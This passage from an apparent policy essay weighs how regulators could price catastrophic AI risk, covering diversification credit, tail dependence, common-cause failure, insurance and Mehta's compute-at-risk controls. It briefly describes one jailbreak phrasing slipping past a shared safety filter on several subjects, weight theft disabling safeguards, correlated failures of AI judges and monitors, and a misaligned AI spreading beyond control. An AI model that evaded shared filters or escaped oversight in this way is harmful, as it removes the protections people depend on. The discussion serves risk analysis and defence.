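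The objection is therefore right about the intent behind these definitions, but whether it is right about a rule's effects depends on how the rule uses the definition. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report incidents. A developer has to plan for both mass casualties and huge financial losses, and doing more about one does not excuse it from the other, so these requirements set no exchange rate between the two.

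This would change if a regulator capped the total probability of catastrophe, or charged developers in proportion to it. Suppose the cap were 3.01%, the ceiling for the invented developer. The developer could cut the chance of its $5 billion cyberattack from 2% to 1.99%, let the chance of its biological event double from 0.01% to 0.02%, and still comply. This would remove $500,000 of expected damage and add ten expected deaths, so the rule would in effect value a life at $50,000. If the regulator also used SB 53's definition of catastrophe, a corrupted election in which nobody was hurt and no property was damaged would not count towards the cap, and the developer could let that risk grow without reducing any other.

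## Can a developer get credit for having risks that do not strike together?

A developer that had to hold money against every harm would probably ask for the diversification credit described earlier, since the worst cyberattack and the worst biological event its systems might cause are unlikely to happen in the same year. European insurance law already allows this credit. Under the rules, quoted by Pfeifer (2012) in *Correlation, tail dependence and diversification*, a good outcome on one risk can offset a bad outcome on another if the two are not fully correlated.

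### The square-root formula

The EU rules calculate this credit from the correlation between two risks, written ρ. It is 1 when the losses always rise and fall in step, and 0 when a high loss on one says nothing about whether the loss on the other will be above or below its average. If one risk needs capital of a and the other needs b, the formula is:

combined capital = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

Suppose two risks each need $10 billion. At a correlation of 1, they need $20 billion together, so there is no credit. At 0.5 they need $17.3 billion, and at 0 they need $14.1 billion, a credit of $5.9 billion.

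The formula comes from how standard deviations, which measure how much a loss varies from year to year, add together. The square of a total's standard deviation equals a² + b² + 2ρab, where a and b are the standard deviations of its two parts. For losses that follow the bell curve, capital at the 99.9% level is about 3.1 times the standard deviation, both for each risk alone and for the two together. The 3.1 cancels out, so the same equation holds for capital.

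This works only if the same multiple applies to each risk and to the total, which is true when the risks have an elliptical joint distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. *Aggregation and the use of copulas* (2012), an actuarial presentation, gives the formula and says it is wrong in any other case.

Losses from AI catastrophes do not follow a bell curve. In the invented developer example, the biological event kills nobody in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and 100,000 people in the remaining year. For risks like this, the formula can be wrong in either direction. The two independent investments described earlier, each with a 2% chance of losing $50 million, needed $50 million together. The formula gives $70.7 million, so it grants too little credit.

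The formula can also grant far too much credit. If two independent risks each have a 0.08% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, each has a value-at-risk of zero at the 99.9% level, like the biological event. But the chance that at least one of them strikes is almost 0.16%, so their combined value-at-risk is $10 billion. Both the formula and plain addition would give a total of zero. A developer that faced both risks could escape the whole charge by moving one into a subsidiary, without making anyone safer.

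### Measures that reward diversification

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". A position that always loses at least as much as another should need at least as much capital. Doubling every loss should double the capital. Adding $1 billion of safe cash should lower the requirement by $1 billion. Two risks together should never need more capital than the sum of what each needs alone, a property called subadditivity. Value-at-risk has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that using value-at-risk can discourage diversification.

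Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, is coherent. For one of the 0.08% risks, those years are made up of 0.08% with a $10 billion loss and 0.02% with no loss, so expected shortfall is $8 billion. Two such risks need $16 billion if assessed separately but only slightly more than $10 billion if assessed together, so the developer gets credit for combining them.

However, a coherent measure does not provide a common unit of loss, so nobody can check the last two properties for a cyberattack and a biological event until somebody has put a price on deaths.

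### What correlation misses

Two risks may be nearly unrelated in ordinary years and still produce their worst losses together. At a bank, small data-entry errors and card fraud usually have different causes, but a botched new computer system could cause a wave of both. Tail dependence measures how likely one risk is to have an extreme loss given that the other does, as the threshold for "extreme" keeps rising.

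Correlation can be a very poor description of how risks strike together, as the theft of a model shows. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Suppose half of the invented developer's 0.01% chance of a biological event comes from theft of its model's weights, and the thieves would always use the model for a cyberattack too. The chance of both harms in the same year is then about 51 in a million, against 2 in a million if they were independent, and about half of biological events would come with a cyberattack.

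Yet the correlation between the two harms would be only 0.035. It could not exceed 0.07 even if every biological event came with a cyberattack, because cyberattacks are so much more common. If a regulator put 0.035 into the square-root formula, two requirements of $10 billion each would combine to $14.4 billion, giving the developer nearly the full credit for independent risks.

Estimating tail dependence directly is no easier. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) observes that there is always a level of loss beyond which no data exist, so any choice of tail dependence is somewhat arbitrary. It also says that standard methods in both banking and insurance rules rest on the fallacy that correlations are enough to describe how risks depend on one another.

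### Shared causes and the size of the credit

A regulator can ask whether two harms share causes, and how often they would occur together, even when one is measured in dollars and the other in deaths. None of the probabilities in the theft example depended on the value assigned to a death. But the regulator needs a common loss scale to decide how much less capital a developer should have to hold.

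To see how much, suppose a rule required the developer to hold enough money to cover the full cost of both its $5 billion cyberattack and its biological event. Suppose also that everyone agreed the two were independent and that the square-root formula was good enough.

| Value of a death | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Both harms, added | Both harms, by the formula | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5 billion | $10 billion | $7.1 billion | 29% |
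| $1 million | $100 billion | $105 billion | $100.1 billion | 4.6% |
| $10 million | $1,000 billion | $1,005 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.5% |

At $10 million per death, the loss from the biological event is so much larger than the loss from the cyberattack that there is little to diversify. The developer would have a reason to argue both that its risks are independent and that each death should be assigned a low dollar value.

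A cap on the total probability of catastrophe, discussed earlier, avoids pricing the harms but can favour the wrong developer, one whose catastrophes happen together. If the three harms were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 2.99%. If the corrupted election and the biological event happened only in years that also had a cyberattack, that chance would fall to 2%.

### What nuclear engineers do about common causes

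Nuclear engineers have studied shared causes of failure for half a century without putting a monetary value on a meltdown. A power plant has backup pumps, valves and sensors so that no single failure leads to an accident, but one cause can disable several of them, which is called a common-mode failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the tap that feeds them, or because somebody calibrated both wrongly. He distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. He writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

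*Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) was an early attempt to quantify failures that share a cause. The most widely used method today is the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group.

If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each one's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables all three, that cause alone makes them fail together once in a thousand. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the independent figure to one in a hundred million but leave the one in a thousand unchanged.

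Even a small beta can make joint failure much more likely. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers can answer a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about physical separation, diversity of design, staff training and similar matters. They then convert the score into a beta. Rausand gives the resulting range as 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their readings. At 0.5%, the three safeguards would all fail about once in 20,000, about 50 times the rate for independent failures.

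The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a "presumably conservative" beta of 10% for a first pass. It also reports that most recent plant studies had found that common causes contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

The model is crude because it allows a shared cause to disable only one component or all of them, never two out of three. Engineers also have few joint failures from which to estimate beta. But the model requires only a count of failures, so an AI regulator could use it in every domain, whatever the unit of harm.

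Software makes the problem worse. Hardware with a common defect often fails at different times, and Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, credit this difference in timing with helping reactors cope with past common-mode failures. Identical software in identical backup systems can fail in all of them at once, and copies of a language model are identical software.

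### Common causes in AI

Theft of the model's weights is the clearest common cause of a developer's risks, because it removes several safeguards in every domain. The developer can ban a terrorist's account, filter a hacker's requests and watch for political propaganda only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

A flaw in one safeguard can also affect several domains at once. If a developer uses the same filter to block questions about pathogens and about breaking into banks, a phrasing that gets past it on one subject may well work on the other. Many products may also depend on one underlying model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the exploitable defects of a large model can pass unnoticed to every smaller model that developers train to imitate it.

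Different developers' models can fail together too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of a single model that everyone relies on from the correlated failure of several models. Correlated failure is a danger to the whole industry that no developer's own capital would cover.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

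Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since some wrong answers would tempt anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and attributed many of these errors to an attractive but wrong option. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Hard questions alone don't seem to explain a gap that wide.

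The pattern persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better, a job developers increasingly give to AI when they train and check other AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

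Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' errors on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, although a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. The correlation evidently depends heavily on which models a developer combines and for what task.

Measuring pairs of models may also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of hard mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. A statistical model that included tail dependence predicted 2.6%. Every model failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above both predictions.

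Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all safeguards fail at once. Suppose three safeguards face four equally common kinds of attack. One kind defeats all three, and each of the others defeats a different single safeguard. Each safeguard then fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as independence implies. If instead one kind defeats none of them and each of the others defeats a different pair, the rates for single safeguards and pairs stay the same, but the three never all fail together. A regulator who tested safeguards two at a time could not tell these cases apart.

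### Is a monoculture always worse?

Farmers who plant a single crop variety risk losing the whole harvest to one disease, and critics see a similar risk in everyone using the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan put this argument into mathematical form in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations all make the same mistakes.

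Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model chosen at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably weak candidates, so the gap overstates how many people were rejected everywhere because of shared errors.

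Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the general complaint about algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that an analogy with farming is not enough to condemn it, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity. Their doubts concern decisions such as hiring and lending, and apply poorly to safeguards, because developers use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

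### Should the credit be zero?

A regulator could refuse all credit and add up the requirements. One reason to do so is limited evidence. The Basel Committee wanted banks to show that their models did not underestimate joint extreme events, and an AI regulator would have far less evidence to go on. Another reason is Nagaraj and Lee's theoretical argument, cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), that diversification cannot remove the systematic risk from shared foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run.

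Refusing credit isn't always cautious, though, because a sum of value-at-risk figures can understate the combined risk, as it did for the two 0.08% risks. A regulator who wants the sum to be a safe upper limit should instead add up figures from a coherent measure such as expected shortfall.

The case for some credit is that many risks are separate. While Basel II was being drafted, Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon objected in *Correlation and diversification effects in operational risk modelling* to its assumption that operational losses are highly correlated, and asked what internal fraud has to do with damage to buildings. Many AI harms are separate too. Criminals attack banks for money in any year, people who interfere in an election have to act around its date, and a terrorist who wants a biological weapon needs a laboratory as well as a model. The same flaw in a model may help all of them,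 but they don't all act at the same time.

Zero credit also gives a developer no reason to keep its safeguards separate, even though separation can be worthwhile. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Buying models from several companies is a less reliable way to gain independence. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) likewise calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. Diversity can also reduce accuracy. The mixed panel's majority vote was right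 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

It is better to start with no credit for harms that involve the same model, because a regulator has so little evidence that these harms are independent, and a wrong guess could leave it unprepared for several catastrophes at once. But a developer should be able to earn credit by showing that its safeguards share no important cause of failure. Nuclear practice is a reasonable precedent. In its guidance, the IAEA generally treats fully diverse components as immune to common causes of failure, but warns analysts to check whether they contain identical parts. For AI, that would mean checking whether two apparently different monitors started from the same base model, were trained on the same data or depend on the same staff.

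A regulator can give this kind of credit as a lower probability instead of a smaller sum of money. Suppose the invented developer's biological event can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and replacing one with a genuinely different design cuts beta from 10% to 5%. The chance that all three fail drops from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If nothing else changes, the developer's expected deaths fall from ten a year to five, and the regulator can recognise the improvement without putting a dollar value on those lives.

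## What could a capital charge on AI developers be proportional to?

A lower chance of catastrophe saves a developer money only if some rule charges it for risk. A charge could help absorb losses, deter risk-taking, or make developers pay for the harm they do to others. A charge that does one of these well can do another badly, as in the case of the invented developer's cyberattack, which has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion loss.

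To absorb that loss, the developer would have to hold $5 billion, which it would keep unless the attack happened. If it then bought the safeguard that halves the chance to 1%, it would still have to hold $5 billion at the 99.9% level used for banks. The requirement would protect the victims but give the developer no reason to buy the safeguard.

A yearly payment equal to the expected harm would be a better deterrent. The safeguard would cut the payment from $100 million to $50 million, saving more than its $40 million cost. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. It makes the developer pay for harm to others, though the victims get nothing unless the government passes the money on. It is also a slow way to build a reserve, since the developer would need 50 years to pay in $5 billion.

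### The charge depends on the price of a death

The cyberattack is the easy case, because its harm is already in dollars. If the charge also covers the biological event, which kills ten people a year on average, the regulator has to choose a value for a death:

| Value of a death | Yearly charge | Saved by the cyber safeguard | Saved by the biological safeguard | Saved by the election safeguard |
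|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $110 million | $50 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $10 million | $200 million | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $20 million | $300 million | $50 million | $100 million | Nothing |

Each safeguard costs $40 million, so a developer that wanted only to save money would buy the biological safeguard if each death were priced at $10 million, but not at $1 million. It would never buy the election safeguard, because a corrupted election still has no price and adds nothing to the charge.

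Pricing deaths also affects what a developer owes for risks that kill nobody. Suppose a developer's coding product creates a cyber risk that requires $3 billion of capital. Its biology product could cause 400 deaths, and at $10 million per death that risk requires $4 billion. If the risks are independent and the regulator combines the two amounts with the square-root formula used in insurance, the total is $5 billion. The regulator may then want to divide this total between the two products.

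It could remove one product at a time and see how far the total falls. Removing the coding product lowers the total by $1 billion and removing the biology product lowers it by $2 billion, which leaves $2 billion of the $5 billion total unassigned. The usual solution is to charge each activity by its marginal contribution, meaning how much the total rises when that activity grows slightly. If the coding product's risk grows by 1%, the total rises by about $18 million. At that rate the whole product accounts for $1.8 billion. The same calculation gives $3.2 billion for the biology product, so the two shares add up to the total, as they always do when doubling every activity doubles the total.

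At $20 million per death, the biology product needs $8 billion and the total rises to about $8.5 billion. The coding product's share falls to about $1.05 billion, even though that product hasn't changed. A regulator using this method can't work out the charge for a purely financial risk without first putting a dollar value on deaths.

### Revenue and computing power

A regulator could avoid pricing deaths by charging in proportion to something easier to measure. Revenue is the simplest choice, since companies already report it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. A 2% charge on that revenue would have raised about $326 million, while a charge on profits would have raised nothing.

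But revenue has the same flaw as the business indicator that now sets banks' operational risk capital. The hypothetical developer could buy all three safeguards, and its capital charge would stay the same.

Some of the riskiest models earn no revenue. Mehta notes that developers often use their most capable models internally before they sell anything similar, and that regulation mostly takes effect when they release a product. Models that developers give away also earn nothing, however widely they spread.

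The computing power used in training is a better base in this respect, because a developer uses it whether or not it ever sells the model. A regulator can also measure it before the model is released. But two developers that trained their models with the same amount of computation would owe the same charge, even if only one had removed research on dangerous pathogens from its training data. And a developer that trained the same model with half the computation would halve its charge, even though the model would be no safer.

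### Letting insurers set the price

A government could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might do to others, and leave insurers to set the price. Insurers that have to pay for a disaster have a reason to prevent it. They can inspect a developer, charge it more if it is careless, insist on particular safeguards or refuse to cover it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether this would reduce harm from the most advanced AI. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.)

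The main danger is moral hazard, because a company with insurance has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. One of Trout's more encouraging examples is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the results.

Insurance might also help with "judgment-proof" companies, which could not pay for the damage they cause. Trout asks whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, while many start-ups probably could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might have managed by raising more money from investors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With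 OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company has since raised $65 billion in one funding round in May, at a valuation of $965 billion.

Trout had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that other pressures seemed at least as important. These included the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and competitors benefiting from safety research they did not pay for.

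That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers will cover, not how much harm AI could do. At $10 million per death, the hypothetical biological event would cost $1 trillion, or 50 times as much. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a single event could consume nearly all of it. In its October 2026 filing for a share sale, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

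Insurance can also fall short on much smaller losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Many insurers are now reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the clauses apply to any trained system that can create content, including text and code. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no fully state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost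 cover. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes stricter clauses that remove all cover if the use or development of AI is involved.

Insurers have not stopped covering AI losses entirely. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), which leaves room for disputes over what they cover. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that cyber and property policies may still pay for some AI losses. But these policies offer little protection against a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays on each claim.

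Trout therefore wants the law to require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The developers would have to set up a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to make existing insurers form a pool.

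Even this insurer would have little financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Suppose the invented developer had a $2 billion policy and courts held it liable for both the cyberattack and the biological event. The insurer's expected payout would be $40 million a year for the cyberattack and $200,000 for the biological event. The cyber risk would look 200 times as large to the insurer, although the two risks are equal when each death is valued at $10 million. The biological safeguard costs $40 million but would save the insurer $100,000. If the developer also stood to lose $50 billion of its own assets, the insurer and the developer together would save only $2.6 million.

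An insurer could still require the safeguard, and Trout argues that a specialised insurer would study catastrophic risks closely. But its premiums would give it no reason to spend $40 million on this one. Trout acknowledges that insurance works poorly for widely spread harms and for harms that nobody can trace to a clear cause.

### Charging with controls instead of money

Mehta proposes macro-prudential regulation, which addresses a whole industry's risks as well as each company's. Instead of imposing a capital charge, it would restrict how a developer may use a model. It covers models that developers use internally. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a team specialising in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control,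 or theft and sabotage. Three measures would determine how strictly each model is controlled.

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how far the damage could spread if a model misbehaved:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training, counted in basic arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, on a similar scale, and reflects how many users and other systems it could affect. R would be close to zero for a model isolated from users and other systems, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models.

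In Mehta's example, a company uses Model X as an internal research agent. Training the model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model's autonomy is about 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, and its reach is about 0.15 but could be as high as 0.25. Multiplying the training operations by the best estimates gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The regulator uses the high ends of the ranges, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the strictest tier. This gives companies a reason to disclose more, since doing so can narrow the ranges.

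Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how much time experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deep access to the model. Model X's developer tested it for 1,200 hours, but these count for 360 because the testers were not independent. A contractor's 400 hours count for 196, and a national AI safety institute's 80 hours count for 32 because the institute had limited access. The total is 588.

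The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long and unfamiliar tasks.

| Measure | Unit | Model X | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Weighted operations | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Weighted hours | 588 | At least 1,000 in that tier |
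| Alignment Robustness Score | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 in that tier |

Because Model X falls short on both testing and robustness, the company must restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the system that feeds software into production, and not add users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it. Mehta compares these controls to a bank's capital, but they don't require the company to pay anything.

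The proposal sets separate thresholds for operations, hours of testing and a robustness score, which couldn't sensibly be added together. A poor result on either testing or robustness is enough to tighten the controls, so a developer can't make up for a fragile model by testing it longer. The regulator therefore doesn't have to convert the three measures into a common unit or put a monetary value on a death.

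Each measure still relies on exchange rates, however. Model X needs 412 more weighted hours, which its company could get from 412 hours of work by the national institute with full access, or from about 1,373 hours by its own staff. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders to be replaced after a trial.

The multiplication in Effective Compute-at-Risk also assumes that an autonomy of 0.70 is exactly twice 0.35, which the definition of the autonomy scale does not establish. A second model with half of Model X's autonomy and twice its reach would get the same score as Model X. If evaluators squared every autonomy figure, the scale would still run from 0 to 1 and rank the models' autonomy in the same order, but Model X would score twice as high as the other model. Mehta wants published tables so that every evaluator assigns the same figures, which would make the scores consistent but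 would not show that they were right.

The scale also moves. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy figure would halve, and its cautious score would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X would then leave the strictest tier because a competitor had built a more dangerous system. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate and proposes a separate mechanism that tightens controls across the industry when capabilities rise quickly. That mechanism might offset the drop, but a fixed scale would be safer.

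The larger omission is the harm a model could cause. Compute-at-Risk does not distinguish a model that can design pathogens from one that can only write software if both have the same computation, autonomy and reach. The specialist teams would deal with that difference when reports came in, but the size of the buffer would not reflect it.

### The case for a crude charge

Every available base is flawed, but charging developers nothing would treat harm to others as free. The best argument for a crude charge is Trout's distinction between how carefully a company works and how much it does. Premiums based on size and type of business may not make a developer more careful, but they can discourage it from deploying risky systems so quickly and widely. Even a rough charge therefore helps if competition is pushing developers to do too much too soon.

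Cyber insurance offers some evidence, according to Trout, that insurers can price a whole market's risk reasonably well. The NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4% of premiums, partly because their policies had exclusions and limits. Trout cautions that this is not good evidence of whether they priced each customer correctly.

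The objection is that developers will reduce whatever the regulator measures without reducing the risk. Banks did this with their own risk models by choosing favourable assumptions. Under the Basel rules, the risk-weighted assets a bank uses to calculate its required capital now can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method, whatever its own model shows. Mehta wants AI developers to publish both their own scores and standardised ones, and outside auditors to check them.

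These measures would catch a developer that misreported its reach, but not one that reported accurately and lowered its charge without lowering its risk. For example, Model X's company could spend those 1,373 hours repeating tests the model had already passed, though Mehta suggests discounting repeated tests. A good base is hard to reduce without also reducing the risk. Reach meets this standard better than revenue does, because a model connected to fewer systems can usually do less damage if it misbehaves. Reach works less well for theft, since thieves can connect a stolen model to anything.

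A crude charge is worth having if the regulator uses it to discourage activity and requires safeguards separately. The American oil spill fund shows why a charge alone is not enough. Its main source of income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### Harm that money cannot repair

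A bank's capital can replace money the bank has lost. Money can compensate the relatives of someone killed by a biological weapon, but it can't undo the death. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, there might be no court left to order a payment. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to banks whose capital proves too small in a crisis, but that nothing similar could rescue the world from a misaligned AI system that had already spread.

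A charge can still deter such harm if the developer pays it in advance. Few companies could pay $1 trillion after a biological event, but the hypothetical developer could pay $100 million a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one. Trout suggests governments could charge premiums even for risks to human survival, which no company can insure. The premiums would work as a tax that governments could spend on safety.

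It is hard to decide how large the tax should be. A developer with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, it would owe $80 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. If the chance were one in a billion, it would owe $80 million. Nobody can yet tell these two probabilities apart for a real AI system, even though the higher one would put the developer out of business and the lower one would hardly affect it.

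## How can one harm be weighed against another when they have no shared unit?

A tax on AI risk needs a price for every harm it covers. Even without a tax, a regulator may still have to decide which safeguard a developer should buy first. With $40 million a year, the hypothetical developer can buy a cyber safeguard that removes $50 million of expected loss, a biological safeguard that prevents five expected deaths, or an election safeguard that cuts the chance of a corrupted election from 1% to 0.5%.

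*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) describes incommensurable things as lacking a common measure. Calling things incomparable is a much stronger claim, because it means nobody can rank them at all. Even without a common unit, a regulator can see that corrupting a national election is worse than stealing a dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025) uses the word differently, calling two options incommensurable only when neither is better and they are not equally good.

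### Why hard choices are not ties

The biological and election safeguards may not be equally good, even if a regulator studies them closely and finds neither better than the other. Suppose a supplier offers an improved biological safeguard at the same price, which prevents 5.1 expected deaths instead of five. If the original was exactly as good as the election safeguard, the improved version must be better than the election safeguard. But most people who couldn't choose between the first two would still be unable to choose after the improvement. If they are right that neither option is better, the original two were not equally good.

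The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example of what Chang named the small-improvement argument. He imagined somebody choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, when neither career seems better. Making the legal career slightly better still does not settle the choice. Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. He also thought that refusing to compare things can be part of valuing them. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz argued that somebody who saw companionship as tradable for money would be incapable of companionship. A citizen might be just as indignant about putting a price on a fair election. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

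In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that the options are comparable after all, through a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being on a par. Applied here, her argument uses a series of election safeguards, each slightly weaker than the one before, ending with one that cuts the chance of a corrupted election only from 1% to 0.9999%. The biological safeguard is clearly better than that one, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the biological safeguard must be comparable with every safeguard in the series, including the first. Critics suspect this works like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

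John Broome thinks these comparisons are hard because "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Better" may have borderline cases too. Broome's main argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. But everyone already accepts that words can be vague, so his view explains hard choices without adding a new relation between values. Others believe that one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and that people just don't know which.

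These views give a regulator different advice:

| View | How the biological and election safeguards compare | What the regulator may do |
|---|---|---|
| Raz: incomparable | Neither is better, and they are not equal | Choose either |
| Chang: on a par | Comparable, but neither better nor equal | Choose either, then commit to it |
| Broome: vague | No definite answer to which is better | Possibly no definite answer to which choice is justified |
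| Hidden ranking | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Look for more evidence before choosing |

The advice in the first row depends on what counts as a justified choice. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one when no other is better. Two incomparable safeguards pass only the second test. A law requiring a regulator to mandate "the best" safeguard could therefore leave it with no lawful choice, while a law forbidding it to pass over a better one would let it pick either. Chang rejects the second test, so it matters to her that hard cases are on a par rather than incomparable.

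More research helps most if the last view is correct. Under the other three, a regulator could know every probability exactly and still face a hard choice.

### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

An economist might reply that the debate makes no practical difference, because every choice implies an exchange rate between harms. A regulator that picks the biological safeguard over the cyber safeguard gives up $50 million to save five lives, so it acts as if a life were worth at least $10 million, whatever it believes about whether lives and money can be compared.

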